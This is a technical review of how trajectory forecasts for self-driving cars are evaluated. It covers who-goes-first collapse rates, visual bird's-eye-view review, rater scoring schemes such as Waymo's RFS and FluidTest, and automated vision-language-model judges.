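A recording shows only the order in which two cars actually went. To test whether the opposite order was still possible, Hugenholtz and colleagues simulate two continuations, called *roll-outs*, at every frame. In one, car A accelerates and car B brakes, and in the other, B accelerates and A brakes. Both cars stay on their recorded paths and only their speeds change. An order counts as feasible if the simulated cars don't collide. Scoring starts at most 6 seconds before the last frame in which both orders are feasible and ends at that frame.

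The roll-outs stay within comfortable acceleration limits of 1.47 m/s² along the road and 1.18 m/s² sideways. A car at 10 m/s needs 34 metres to stop when braking at 1.47 m/s², but only about 7 metres when braking hard at 7 m/s². An outcome the paper calls inevitable is therefore one that nobody can change comfortably. The cars may still be some seconds from the conflict point, and a driver could still reverse the order by braking hard.

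### The three rates

Each sample is one pair of cars at one frame. Let $h_{\text{true}}$ be the recorded order, $h_1$ the order in the likeliest forecast, $H_{\text{pred}}$ the set of orders found in all $K$ forecasts, and $H_{\text{feas}}$ the set of feasible orders. Then a sample is

$$\text{correct if } h_1=h_{\text{true}},\qquad \text{covered if } h_{\text{true}}\in H_{\text{pred}},\qquad \text{collapsed if } H_{\text{feas}}\not\subseteq H_{\text{pred}} .$$

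The correct, covered and collapse rates are the shares of samples that meet each condition. The collapse rate counts every sample in which a feasible order is missing from all the forecasts, even if that order was very unlikely, and it doesn't depend on what the drivers did.

Hugenholtz and colleagues also measure the time between when the most likely forecast became correct for good and when the outcome was settled. A time of zero means the forecast was still wrong in the last frame in which either road user could have gone first.

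### Scene 0103, frame by frame

The paper's worked example has the ego vehicle and one other car. AgentFormer makes five forecasts at each frame, and frames are half a second apart. The recorded order corresponds to a clockwise rotation.

| Frames | Likeliest forecast | All five forecasts | Feasible orders | Correct | Covered | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | clockwise | clockwise only | both | yes | yes | yes |
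| 11–12 | anticlockwise | both | both | no | yes | no |
| 13–15 | clockwise | clockwise only | both | yes | yes | yes |
| 16 | clockwise | clockwise only | clockwise only | not scored | not scored | not scored |

AgentFormer's likeliest forecast gives the right order in 9 of the 11 scored frames, and its set of forecasts includes the right order in all 11. Mode collapse occurs in the same 9 frames (82 per cent) where the likeliest forecast is correct, so a high collapse rate can accompany a high correct rate. The likeliest forecast stays correct from 1.5 seconds before the outcome is fixed. The paper classes the forecasts for this pair as inconsistent because the likeliest order changes twice.

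Hugenholtz's (2024) master's thesis *Mode Collapse Happens*, which preceded the paper, describes the cars' motion. At the start, the ego vehicle was moving and the other car was standing still, so the anticlockwise order looked more likely. The constant-velocity baseline predicted the right order only 1 second before the end, once the speeds had changed. AgentFormer's early forecasts got the order right but omitted the anticlockwise order, which the cars' speeds suggested at that point.

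The forecast at frame 15 was also right for a poor reason. A vehicle was already turning left, but AgentFormer's most likely path had it turning right, against the direction of traffic. The sample counted as correct because the rotation was still clockwise.

### Results on the 41 pairs

The next table gives the results for six-second forecasts, with all rates as percentages. The "oracle" is an artificial forecaster that is given the paths the cars will take but not their speeds. It tries constant speed, braking and acceleration for each interacting car, discards combinations in which cars collide, and keeps the five with the highest average speed.

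| | AgentFormer | Constant velocity | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rate | 74.0 | 80.6 | 86.0 |
| Covered rate | 89.3 | 80.6 | 100.0 |
| Collapse rate | 69.8 | 100.0 | 18.6 |
| Pairs right from the first scored frame | 56.1 | 78.0 | 73.2 |
| Pairs still wrong at the last scored frame | 9.8 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

For two cars driving straight towards a crossing, the constant-velocity baseline predicts that the car with the shorter time to arrival (distance divided by speed) goes first. It got the order right from the start in 32 of the 41 pairs, compared with 23 for AgentFormer's most likely forecast. The baseline's collapse rate is always 100 per cent because it produces a single forecast, which can contain only one order.

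AgentFormer's advantage is its five guesses, which include the true order more often than the baseline's one. The published rates also show how those guesses divide, given that both orders were feasible in every scored sample:

| Orders among AgentFormer's five forecasts | Share of samples |
|---|---|
| Only the order that happened | 59.1% |
| Both orders | 30.2% |
| Only the order that didn't happen | 10.7% |

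AgentFormer's most likely forecast had the right order in 74.0 per cent of samples. This includes the 59.1 per cent of samples in which all five forecasts had the right order. In another 30.2 per cent, the five forecasts included both orders, and the most likely one was right in about half of these (14.9 per cent of all samples), no better than chance. Some of these cases may have been evenly balanced, but a planner that used only the most likely forecast would have acted on the wrong order in about half of the 30.2 per cent.

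The 10.7 per cent are more serious for a contingency planner, which can prepare for an unlikely future only if the forecast contains it.

AgentFormer has the best distance score of the three, although its most likely forecast is the worst at predicting who goes first. Over the whole validation set, the joint minFDE for its five forecasts is 6.48 metres, against 9.04 for constant velocity and 8.41 for the oracle. A developer who chose by joint minFDE would therefore pick AgentFormer. The distances cover all scenes, while the order was scored on only 41 pairs, so the two results don't come from the same cases.

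Shortening the forecasts to three seconds raises AgentFormer's correct rate to 83.4 per cent and the baseline's to 87.0 per cent, so the baseline still does better.

### How much can 41 pairs show?

AgentFormer got four of the 41 pairs (9.8 per cent) wrong to the end, and the baseline got one (2.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for AgentFormer's rate runs from about 4 to 23 per cent. The baseline's lead was larger at the first scored frame, at nine pairs, but we can't tell whether chance could explain it because the paper doesn't report how many pairs only AgentFormer got right. The samples behind the 74.0 and 80.6 per cent figures aren't independent, because successive frames of one pair look much alike.

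The test also favours the baseline. Only six pairs have forecasts for six seconds before the outcome was settled, and most have just a few frames. By then one driver has often already slowed down, so the current speeds show who will go first. In scene 0795, a merge with a longer lead-up, AgentFormer had the right order 4.5 seconds ahead and the baseline 3.5 seconds ahead. More pairs like this one might narrow the baseline's lead or reverse it.

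In some of the scenes that Hugenholtz illustrates, AgentFormer predicted too much movement. In scene 0108, the ego vehicle was standing still. The baseline predicted that it would stay still and had the right order throughout, while AgentFormer's most likely forecast was wrong until 1.5 seconds before the end. A newer forecaster may not have this fault.

A wrong prediction at the last scored frame isn't always dangerous. In scene 0629, one of the four pairs, the two cars were still fairly far apart. AgentFormer correctly predicted that the other car would be faster than the ego vehicle, but the routes it predicted for the two cars gave the wrong direction of rotation.

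A missing order may also be harmless. AgentFormer's collapse rate is 69.8 per cent, but in 59.1 per cent of samples the order it left out didn't happen. Scene 0035 has a collapse rate of 100 per cent, yet Hugenholtz considers the missing order highly unlikely given the cars' speeds. The rate gives a one-in-a-thousand future the same weight as a one-in-three future, and it rises as the cars get closer, when dropping the less likely order is often reasonable. The collapse rate alone is therefore weak evidence of danger. The 10.7 per cent of samples in which the true order was missing is stronger evidence, because those orders did happen.

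Hugenholtz and colleagues argue that no forecaster with five futures can avoid collapse altogether, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of cars. Three separate conflicts have eight possible combinations of who goes first. But the collapse rate is calculated one pair at a time, so two futures with opposite orders for every pair would be enough to avoid collapse, provided that the cars could drive both. Some of the oracle's 18.6 per cent may therefore come from its preference for the fastest combinations, which can all have the same car going first.

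### Categorical Traffic Transformer

The study included a second learned model, designed to prevent this kind of collapse. *Categorical Traffic Transformer* (Chen, Tonkens and Pavone, 2023) describes a forecaster (CTT) that first predicts a category for the scene and then draws paths to fit it. The category specifies which lane each agent will end up in and how each pair of agents will rotate about each other (clockwise, anticlockwise or static). The developers can train the first step directly because the recordings show the true category. They penalise the second step whenever a path contradicts its category.

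The results reported by Chen, Tonkens and Pavone don't support their claim that this design avoids mode collapse "completely". With $M$ lanes and $N$ agents, a scene has $M^N\times 3^{N(N-1)/2}$ possible categories, which is 59,049 for four agents and three lanes, so CTT can draw paths for only a small selection. Those paths don't always match their category either, and had the specified rotation in 92.9 per cent of cases on nuScenes and 86.0 per cent on Waymo's data.

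CTT did predict the rotation better than AgentFormer in the developers' own tests:

| | nuScenes, correct | nuScenes, covered | Waymo, correct | Waymo, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 81.7% | 92.0% | 42.5% | 43.9% |
| CTT | 88.8% | 95.0% | 79.3% | 89.6% |

These percentages aren't comparable with those for the 41 pairs, because they include the static class and come from a different selection of conflicts. AgentFormer's collapse on Waymo's data also suggests that the model was poorly fitted. Its most likely predicted path ended an average of 7.86 metres from the true end point, compared with 2.67 metres for CTT.

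Hugenholtz and colleagues couldn't reproduce CTT's results. With the published code and weights, CTT's forecasts for a scene were all identical, and for some agents it produced none. They filled those gaps by assuming the car stood still. CTT then had a correct rate of 49.3 per cent, which they say doesn't represent its real performance. Its scores for whole pairs (40.0 per cent right from the start, 53.3 per cent wrong to the end) can't come from 41 pairs, though they would fit 15 or 30. The study's findings about learned forecasters therefore rest on AgentFormer alone.

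### Do newer forecasters do better?

Researchers still train forecasters on the order of passing. *CogDrive* (2025) uses the same rotation angle to classify interactions as yielding, neutral or aggressive. In *Reasoning Multi-Agent Behavioral Topology for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) train their model BeTop to predict which agents' paths will cross, so that it can focus on those agents.

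Tests of whether forecasts get the order right are harder to find than models trained on it. *Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions* (2025) examines such models but scores their forecasts by joint minADE, joint minFDE and joint NLL. Waymo's interaction benchmark doesn't measure order either. In the 2025 leaderboard snapshot that Zhou and colleagues published, their Parallel ModeSeq has the lowest joint minFDE, 1.69 metres, and the lowest overall miss rate, 37.8 per cent. IMPACT has 2.27 metres and 43.2 per cent. A forecast can count as a miss because it reversed the order, or because it got the order right but put one car a few metres too far along.

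Azevedo, Sabatini and colleagues (2026), in *Future-Interactions-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Braid Theory*, come closer to a direct test. For each pair of agents, they check whether one draws level with the other, measured along the other's direction of travel, and if so on which side. Suppose car A drives east and car B comes from the south. When they draw level, B is still on A's right if A goes first, and already on A's left if B goes first. Each pair gets one of three labels: a crossing on one side, a crossing on the other, or no crossing. The score, *braid similarity*, is the share of labels that a joint forecast gets right.

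Azevedo and colleagues tested QCNet on the validation part of Waymo's interactive data. They also trained a version to predict the labels alongside the paths.

| | Labels right, likeliest forecast | Labels right, best of six | Joint minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 86.0% | 95.1% | 4.53 m |
| QCNet trained on the labels | 87.0% | 95.2% | 4.32 m |

The extra training helped only slightly on average, but a changed label could make a large difference in a single scene. Joint minFDE fell by as much as 1.54 metres in the 793 scenes (about 2 per cent of the data) where the best-of-six score improved.

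QCNet's 86.0 per cent and AgentFormer's 74.0 are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Azevedo and colleagues count correct "no crossing" labels, which are easy to get right because crossings are rarer. They gave crossings eight times the weight in training for that reason. The BeTop paper shows how much such easy cases can raise a score. It compares several ways of picking out interacting agents with the pairs that human annotators marked in Waymo's data. One method classified 95.5 per cent of pairs correctly, but its area under the curve, which measures how well it separated interacting from non-interacting pairs, was 0.500, the same as guessing. The crossing labels scored 96.7 per cent and 0.731.

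The labels can also miss a driver who gives way. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SRefiner*, give the example of a car that slows down to let another pass without their paths ever crossing. The same would apply to a driver who waits at the entry to a junction until the forecast ends. *Spatio-Temporal Retrieval-based Priors for Adaptive Computational Teaching in Driving* (2026) had to apply hand-written filters even to Waymo's interactive scenes to extract those in which one road user yields.

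Azevedo and colleagues don't report results for a constant-velocity baseline or check which orders were feasible, so their test can't show whether QCNet beats that baseline at predicting who goes first, or how often it leaves out an order that is still possible. One of the failures they illustrate does resemble mode collapse between agents. The version trained on the labels was overconfident about one type of crossing, and none of its six predicted futures had one car going straight while the other turned left.

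*Recognize then Resolve* (2025) gives good reason to expect the baseline to remain competitive. It classified which vehicle would rush and which would yield in 901 Argoverse interactions, using the same information as the baseline, the vehicles' speeds and distances to the conflict point. It also describes situations in which both drivers want to go first, and others in which the expected order changes as they approach. A learned forecaster can add the most in these situations, because extrapolating present speeds can't show which driver will back down.

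The newer work supports part of what Hugenholtz and colleagues found. A stronger forecaster on a larger dataset still gets the order wrong for some crossings in its most likely forecast, though one of its other five forecasts often gets it right. The evidence that constant velocity predicts the order better than a learned model still comes only from AgentFormer and 41 pairs.

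## How are forecasts checked by eye on a bird's-eye view, and how far can that be trusted?

Most forecasting papers include a few drawings of roads seen from above, with the predicted paths laid over the lanes. This *bird's-eye view* can reveal faults that the usual scores miss, such as a path that runs over a pavement or a turn that none of the forecasts includes. But somebody has to choose and judge the scenes, and both steps can go wrong.

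### What the drawing contains

A typical drawing shows the lanes, each agent's recent track, the predicted paths and the path the agent actually took. The colours are not standardised. For MoCAR, Xu and colleagues use blue for the past, orange for the predictions and green for the recorded future, with darker orange for more probable paths. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses green for the predictions and red for the recorded future. A reader moving from one paper to the other can easily mistake a prediction for the recorded future.

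Two crossing lines don't show whether the cars reach the crossing point at the same time. Marks at regular time intervals help. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025), which compares possible paths for the ego vehicle, puts a dot on each path for every half second of travel, so widely spaced dots mean a fast car.

A drawing made from the forecaster's input also has the same gaps as that input, such as missing turn signals and blocked views.

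### Six questions about one junction

Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting to turn left at a crossroads without signals. Car B is approaching from the opposite direction at 10 m/s, and its lane allows it to go straight on or turn right. Car C is waiting in the side street to the ego vehicle's right and wants to drive straight across. The paths of B and C cross 40 metres ahead of B and 15 metres ahead of C. A joint forecaster offers six futures, with made-up probabilities:

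| Future | Car B | Car C | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Straight on at 10 m/s | Waits | 0.30 |
| 2 | Straight on, speeding up to 12 m/s | Waits | 0.20 |
| 3 | Straight on at 10 m/s | Pulls out | 0.10 |
| 4 | Turns right, slowing to 5 m/s | Waits | 0.20 |
| 5 | Turns right at 10 m/s | Waits | 0.15 |
| 6 | Turns right, close to the corner | Pulls out after B has gone | 0.05 |

The reviewer has to allow for the width of the car when checking whether the paths stay on drivable road. In future 6, B's line stays on the road but passes only 0.5 metres from the kerb. If B is 1.8 metres wide, 0.4 metres of the car would be over the pavement.

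One check is whether a car could drive the predicted path. In futures 4 and 5, B turns right along a curve with a radius of 8 metres. This takes a sideways acceleration of 3.1 m/s² at 5 m/s, which is ordinary, but 12.5 m/s² at 10 m/s, which is too much for normal tyres. The lines for the two speeds look identical except for the spacing of their time marks.

The forecast covers both branches open to B, straight on and to the right. But it doesn't include B slowing down to let the ego vehicle turn, although B could stop in 25 metres by braking at a gentle 2 m/s². This gap is easy to overlook because a braking car's line is the same as that of a car that drives on, only shorter, so the longer line would cover it.

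The reviewer should check whether the agents collide, comparing only paths from the same future. In future 3, B reaches the crossing point after 4.0 seconds. If C accelerates at 2 m/s², it gets there after 3.9 seconds, and they crash. B's path in future 1 also crosses C's path in future 6, but the forecaster never predicted those two paths together. Marginal forecasts don't specify which paths occur together, so a crossing in them is only a warning of a possible collision.

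A reviewer can only partly check the probabilities by eye. Adding up similar futures gives 0.60 for B going straight on and 0.40 for B turning right. One scene can't show whether 0.60 is correct, because B will do only one of the two. Checking it takes many scenes, in which events forecast at 0.60 should happen about 60 per cent of the time. A reviewer can still spot gross errors, such as the combined probability of 0.30 given here to futures 3, 5 and 6, which contain a crash or a faulty path. The shading in MoCAR's drawings needs similar caution, because Xu and colleagues tested only how well the probabilities rank the paths, not whether they match how often the paths are taken.

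A viewer can check whether the forecast holds steady over successive frames. If the probability of a right turn jumps from 0.40 to 0.75 and back within a second while B keeps its speed and its place in the lane, the change has no visible cause. If B has begun to brake, the forecast ought to change. A single drawing can't show changes over time, such as AgentFormer's reversals in scene 0103, so Xu and colleagues supply videos as well.

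If B drives straight on at 10 m/s and C waits, exactly as in future 1, the minADE and minFDE are both zero, even though three of the six futures are faulty and an important one is missing. This is why it helps to look at the drawing as well as the score.

### Three published sets of drawings

Three papers from 2026 use drawings as evidence. Xu and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues show forecasts of an agent's path, although forecasting is a secondary task for Xiong and colleagues' model, which ranks recorded scenes by danger. You, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *V2X-WAM*, mainly show a path planned for the ego vehicle. Their system combines the car's own sensors with a roadside camera and lidar.

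| | Xu and colleagues (MoCAR) | Xiong and colleagues | You and colleagues (V2X-WAM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Junctions, roundabouts, curves, straight roads | Merge, roundabout, junction | Left turn, straight on, right turn |
| Reason given for the choice | "Challenging" or "representative"; failures picked by hand from large errors | "Representative" | "Representative" |
| Failures shown | Yes | No | No |

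The most informative of these drawings show MoCAR's failures. Xu and colleagues manually inspected cases from the Argoverse 2 validation set with large displacement errors. MoCAR mostly followed the route that best matched the map, while the real driver chose a direction late or made a less common manoeuvre. In other cases, MoCAR missed a route that the lane layout only weakly indicated. A developer can use these findings, for instance to collect more examples of late turns.

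Xu and colleagues don't say how many cases they inspected, so we can't tell how many "most" refers to. They also started from large errors, so they would miss cases where a forecaster leaves out a dangerous future but the error stays small because the driver happens not to choose it.

Xu and colleagues also draw MoCAR's forecasts beside those of QCNet and DONUT in difficult scenes, and describe the other models' paths as more dispersed or less coherent after a turn. They scored all three models on the 3,007 validation cases in which the agent turned by at least 45 degrees, and these scores help readers judge how much weight to give the drawings.

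| Turns of at least 45° | minFDE₆ | Miss rate | Brier-minFDE₆ |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 2.37 m | 36% | 2.98 |
| DONUT | 2.01 m | 31% | 2.64 |
| MoCAR | 1.99 m | 28% | 2.67 |

MoCAR is clearly better than QCNet on these turns, but its final error is only 2 centimetres lower than DONUT's, and its Brier-minFDE is slightly worse. The gap between MoCAR and DONUT looks larger than that in the drawings. Dispersed paths aren't necessarily a fault if the driver could still have taken any of them.

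Xiong and colleagues draw much stronger conclusions from less evidence. Their predicted paths lie close to the recorded ones in the merge, the roundabout and the junction, and they take the junction panel as evidence of a "deep understanding of road topology and traffic interaction logic". A few good fits can't establish that, because a forecaster could reproduce common paths without modelling who has to give way. Their average joint errors (0.44 metres over the whole path and 1.06 metres at the end) are better evidence of accuracy, but they list no other forecaster's errors for comparison.

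In each V2X-WAM drawing, the ego vehicle's planned path for the next three seconds stays clear of the areas where the model predicts other traffic will be. But a path that avoids the predicted traffic may not avoid the real traffic. In the test by You and colleagues, the predicted and actual occupied areas at three seconds had an overlap of 19.6 per cent (the shared area divided by the combined area). This was the best result of the four models tested, and small shifts in position lower the score sharply because the map's cells are about a metre across and a car is only about two cells wide. The collision rate, which was 0.04 per cent at three seconds, is stronger evidence because it compares the planned path with the recorded movement of other road users.

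### Why a convincing drawing can mislead

Calling a scene "representative" tells the reader little unless the paper says how it was chosen. The Argoverse 2 validation set used for MoCAR has 24,988 cases, so even a forecaster that missed the end point in 90 per cent of them would have about 2,500 hits, more than enough to fill a page with good examples. Xu and colleagues show eight successes. MoCAR's miss rate on sharp turns is 28 per cent, so eight sharp turns drawn at random would all be hits only about 7 per cent of the time.

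Hindsight can also bias the reviewer. When the drawing includes the recorded path, the reviewer looks straight at the nearest predicted path and unintentionally applies the best-of-six rule. In the crossroads example, future 1 matches the recording so well that the missing branch hardly seems to matter. Conversely, a sensible forecast can look foolish when the driver did something odd.

You and colleagues guard against part of this in a separate comparison. To see how much the roadside sensors improve the forecast, they switched off the roadside data for the forecasting part of the model and left everything else unchanged. They compared the two forecasts along a strip of road 6 metres wide, reaching 40 metres in each direction. They placed the strip along the nearest lane on the map, without using the predictions or the recorded future, so they couldn't choose a stretch of road that made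 their model look good. However, they show two scenes and don't give a rule for choosing them.

Some unsafe forecasts also look plausible. The predicted crashes in the two AgentFormer junction scenes are easier to catch because they are visible in the drawing. MoCAR's wrong paths are harder to catch because they follow the lanes and bend smoothly, and a reviewer without the recorded path might well approve them. Timing errors are harder still, because a forecast that has an oncoming car arriving a second late still shows a path of the right shape in the right lane.

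### How Waymo's raters score a path

Reviewers can reduce some of these problems by grading paths according to fixed rules. The best-known scheme is Waymo's Rater Feedback Score (RFS), which applies to paths planned for the ego vehicle, not to forecasts of other agents. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The dataset contains 4,021 recordings, each 20 seconds long, showing situations that make up less than 0.03 per cent of daily driving, including unprotected turns with poor visibility and drivers who break the rules at traffic lights.

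For each recording, the raters pick the moment when the driver has to make a decision. A learned model generates up to 64 possible paths from there, and software narrows them to a varied selection, usually fewer than 12. The raters choose three and grade each from 0 to 10. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Raters can deduct more when faults combine. At least one of the three paths must score 6 or more, the minimum to count as safe and feasible.

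A new planner then gets its score by comparison with these three paths. If rated path $i$ has grade $s_i$, the score at a given time is

$$\max_i\; s_i\times 0.1^{\max(r_i-1,\,0)},\qquad r_i=\max\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{along}}}{\tau_{\text{along}}},\frac{\Delta_{\text{across}}}{\tau_{\text{across}}}\right).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the distance between the planner's position and the rated position, along and across the direction of travel, and $\tau$ is the permitted distance. The planner gets the full grade inside this window and loses points quickly outside it. RFS averages the scores at 3 and 5 seconds and never falls below 4. At higher speeds, the window at 5 seconds allows 7.2 metres along the road and 1.8 metres across it. As with Waymo's miss rate, both limits are half as large at low starting speeds.

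These windows allow a lot of movement for a car entering a junction. Suppose the car waits at the line in a rated path with a grade of 10. A planner that has crept forward 2 metres after three seconds and 3.5 metres after five also scores 10, although the front of its car may now be in the way of cross traffic.

The grades are also hard to interpret. Song and colleagues objected that nobody could tell what separates a 7 from an 8 without published grading rules. Xu, Lin and colleagues have since described the deductions, but an 8 can still mean either one safety fault or two cases of needless braking and inefficiency.

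Raters can also play the recording forward and compare each path with the recorded movements of the other road users. This hindsight helps them find real collisions, but it may also make a risky path look harmless, for example if a cyclist happened to slow down just as the car pulled out.

### FluidTest: is the planned path worse than the expert's?

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, replaced grades with a single question. In their method, FluidTest, annotators are asked whether a planner's path adds a threat that the expert driver's path doesn't have, and they answer yes, no or not sure. Like RFS, FluidTest judges planned paths rather than forecasts, and annotators see the paths projected into camera images rather than from above. It is therefore indirect evidence about bird's-eye-view review, but it measures whether several people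 looking at the same path reach the same verdict, which the three sets of drawings don't show.

Sun and colleagues started from the 479 validation scenes in Waymo's dataset. They removed scenes with an obviously uncertain future, scenes in which the expert kept a constant velocity, and scenes with serious camera errors, which left 151. Annotators could replay the previous second from all the cameras and enlarge details. Labelling took about five to seven seconds per scene on average, which is too little time to work through a list like the six questions above.

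Five people labelled the paths of a planner called Poutine. Three were researchers on the project, who agreed on 79.31 per cent of scenes, leaving out those marked "not sure". Sun and colleagues also report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7145, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

$P_o$ is how often two annotators agree on average, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by guessing in the same proportions. The two published figures are consistent if all three researchers gave the same answer in 79.31 per cent of scenes. Pairs of researchers would then agree 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 52 per cent by chance, and the three would have split two to one in about a fifth of the scenes, even though Sun and colleagues had already removed the most uncertain ones.

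The two lay annotators were less consistent. Sun and colleagues say these annotators found it hard to work out from the projected lines how the car would move. Training probably explains part of the difference, because two of the three researchers were at first about as inconsistent as the lay annotators and improved after Sun and colleagues added more examples to the instructions. The lay annotators never had the same training, so the result doesn't show that only experts can do this work. The researchers' agreement also partly reflects their shared instructions, so it doesn't prove that their judgments were correct.

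The published disagreements seem like they could arise with any drawing. In two scenes, a path drifted left, and some annotators considered this harmless because they thought the road was one-way or saw no oncoming traffic. In two others, the path moved slightly towards traffic cones or onto a double yellow line, and some annotators missed this or thought it was too small to matter.

Sun and colleagues then assessed three planners on the same 151 scenes. AI agents sorted the threats into 32 types, most taken from California's driver handbook, and checked them against decision diagrams. People reviewed the cases the agents couldn't settle. The table gives each planner's average displacement error over five seconds and the share of scenes with an added threat.

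| Planner | Displacement error | Any added threat | Collision | Priority | Driving quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% | 10% | 33% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% | 7% | 28% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% | 12% | 29% |

Of the three planners, Poutine has the lowest displacement error but the most added threats, while RAP has the highest error and the fewest added threats. This supports the earlier finding that distance is a poor measure of danger, although the errors are close together and three planners are too few to establish a trend.

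About half of the 65 per cent figure comes from driving quality, which covers faults such as drifting sideways for no reason or driving too slowly. Poutine's paths added a collision threat in 17 per cent of scenes. That is still a lot, but these scenes are unusually difficult, and a "threat" includes risks that might never lead to a crash. Sun and colleagues had to rebuild Poutine because its developers hadn't released it.

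FluidTest and RFS often give conflicting results. According to FluidTest, 40 per cent of the paths with the highest RFS had an added threat. Sun and colleagues show three paths with a perfect RFS of 10. One doesn't yield to a cyclist, although the expert did. Another creeps into a junction while the expert stays still. In both scenes, the reference path that Waymo's raters had graded 10 does the same thing, so two groups of human reviewers reached opposite verdicts. The third heads for the edge of the road during a left turn but is close enough to a good path to score 10.

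Hindsight may explain the opposite verdicts. Waymo's raters could see what the other road users went on to do, whereas FluidTest's annotators could see only the past second and the expert's path. But the expert's path also gives some hindsight, since it shows what a careful driver decided. A planner that found a different safe solution might look wrong by comparison.

Sun and colleagues argue that their FluidTest labels are more reliable than RFS because the labels identify failures by different planners in the same scenes. Of the 63 scenes in which annotators flagged RAP, they also flagged Poutine in 46 (73 per cent). When scenes were instead ranked by RFS, the overlap between the two planners' worst tenths was only 25 per cent. This comparison is unfair to RFS, because larger groups overlap more by chance. Annotators flagged Poutine in 80 of the 151 scenes, so a random choice of scenes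 for RAP would produce an overlap of about 53 per cent. When Sun and colleagues used the worst half by RFS, the overlap was 70 per cent, almost the same as for FluidTest.

### Can a model do the reviewing?

Human review is slow, so several groups have tried to automate it with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. DriveCritic, by Song and colleagues, comes closest to a bird's-eye review. It receives three camera images, the ego vehicle's speed and acceleration, two rule-based scores, and a bird's-eye-view map showing two possible paths for the vehicle. It must choose the better path. A human driver took one path in each pair.

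DriveCritic chose the same path as the human annotator on 76.0 per cent of 1,166 test pairs. GPT-5, without special training, did so on 55.2 per cent, and a standard rule-based score on 41.4 per cent. Song and colleagues had picked pairs that the rule-based score was likely to get wrong, so its result here is weak evidence of how well it performs elsewhere. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

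DriveCritic's 76.0 per cent agreement with the annotator is less impressive than it looks. The annotator preferred the human driver's path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, so always choosing that path would have matched 78 per cent of the verdicts, though DriveCritic isn't told which path it is. DriveCritic also changed its verdict in 18 per cent of pairs when Song and colleagues swapped the order of the two paths. Since the lead author annotated the whole test set alone, nobody can tell how many of the mismatches are DriveCritic's mistakes and how many are a matter of taste.

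Two of Song and colleagues' findings are also useful for human reviewers. They got more reliable verdicts with the bird's-eye view than with paths projected into the camera images, which fits the trouble FluidTest's lay annotators had with projected paths. Written guidance also seems to matter. With instructions based on the annotator's own guidelines, GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on 82 per cent of the pairs that differed only in how far the car got. Those pairs may be easier or harder to judge than the ones behind the 55.2 per cent figure, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large.

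Sun and colleagues also found that models need training for this task. Two general-purpose models were right about added threats in 50 and 55 per cent of cases, about the same as guessing. Two models that the team trained on human labels were right in 79 and 83 per cent. When the team removed the scenes on which the researchers disagreed, one trained model got everything right and a smaller one got 93 per cent, but a test set of only 14 scenes could produce these scores.

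*DriveJudge* (2026) combines a vision-language model with rule-based checks that the model can call when needed. Its developers tested it on the 862 DriveCritic pairs that remained after they removed those without a clear preference. Leaving out ambiguous cases makes a test cleaner, but it also makes a judge look more reliable than it would be at a real junction, where ambiguous cases most need a second opinion.

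### Making the review more reliable

Random sampling is the simplest protection against flattering examples. In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) edited hazards into real traffic images and used a vision-language model to review the results. The model approved 3,181 images. To check the model's approvals, they inspected 168 of these images, chosen at random, and rejected 5. This suggests that between about 1 and 7 per cent of all the approved images are flawed, an estimate that hand-picked examples couldn't have provided. For forecasts, a developer could draw junction entries at random before seeing any results, and publish every one drawn.

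A random sample will contain few dangerous situations, so reviewers also need to look at the worst cases. Xu and colleagues picked those by displacement error for MoCAR, but that isn't enough. Rao and colleagues' comparison on nuScenes showed that the largest errors and the riskiest situations are mostly different cases. Reviewers could also use the danger ranking by Xiong and colleagues. Of the 1,000 scenes it ranked as most dangerous in the FLUID dataset, 80 per cent were labelled high-risk. However, dangerous scenes are so common in that dataset that a conventional measure that ranked them no better than chance still reached 58 per cent.

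Reviewers should answer the same questions for every scene, so that they can't concentrate on whatever a forecast does well, and they should be allowed to answer "not sure". They should answer first without seeing the recorded path, then again with it. The first round shows whether the six futures are reasonable given the information the forecaster had, and the second shows whether the forecast missed what the driver did. Reviewers also need time marks on the paths and several successive frames to answer the questions about speed, collisions and steadiness.

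At least three people should judge each scene independently, and some should come from outside the project. FluidTest's results suggest reviewers need shared examples beforehand. Publishing how often they agreed and how often they were unsure lets readers see how much a verdict depends on who gave it. Scenes that reviewers disagree about should stay in the results, since the disagreement may mean the situation is ambiguous for drivers too.

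A paper should state how many scenes its developers looked at, how they chose the ones they printed, and how many of the rest failed. The printed scenes should include failures in proportion to how often they occur. At MoCAR's miss rate on sharp turns, a page of eight such turns chosen at random would contain about two misses.

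## Do more accurate forecasts make the car drive more safely?

Researchers test whether better forecasts lead to safer driving by connecting a forecaster to a planner that drives a simulated car. In these closed-loop tests, more accurate forecasts help up to a point, but the choice of planner and the behaviour of the simulated traffic can matter more.

### The dynamics gap

A forecast changes what the ego vehicle does, and other drivers respond to that. Suppose one forecaster predicts that an oncoming car will brake, so the ego vehicle turns and the oncoming driver brakes in response. Another forecaster predicts that the oncoming car will keep its speed, so the ego vehicle waits and the oncoming car drives through. Each forecast comes true if the ego vehicle acts on it, but a recording contains only one of the outcomes, and scoring against it would count the other forecast as wrong.

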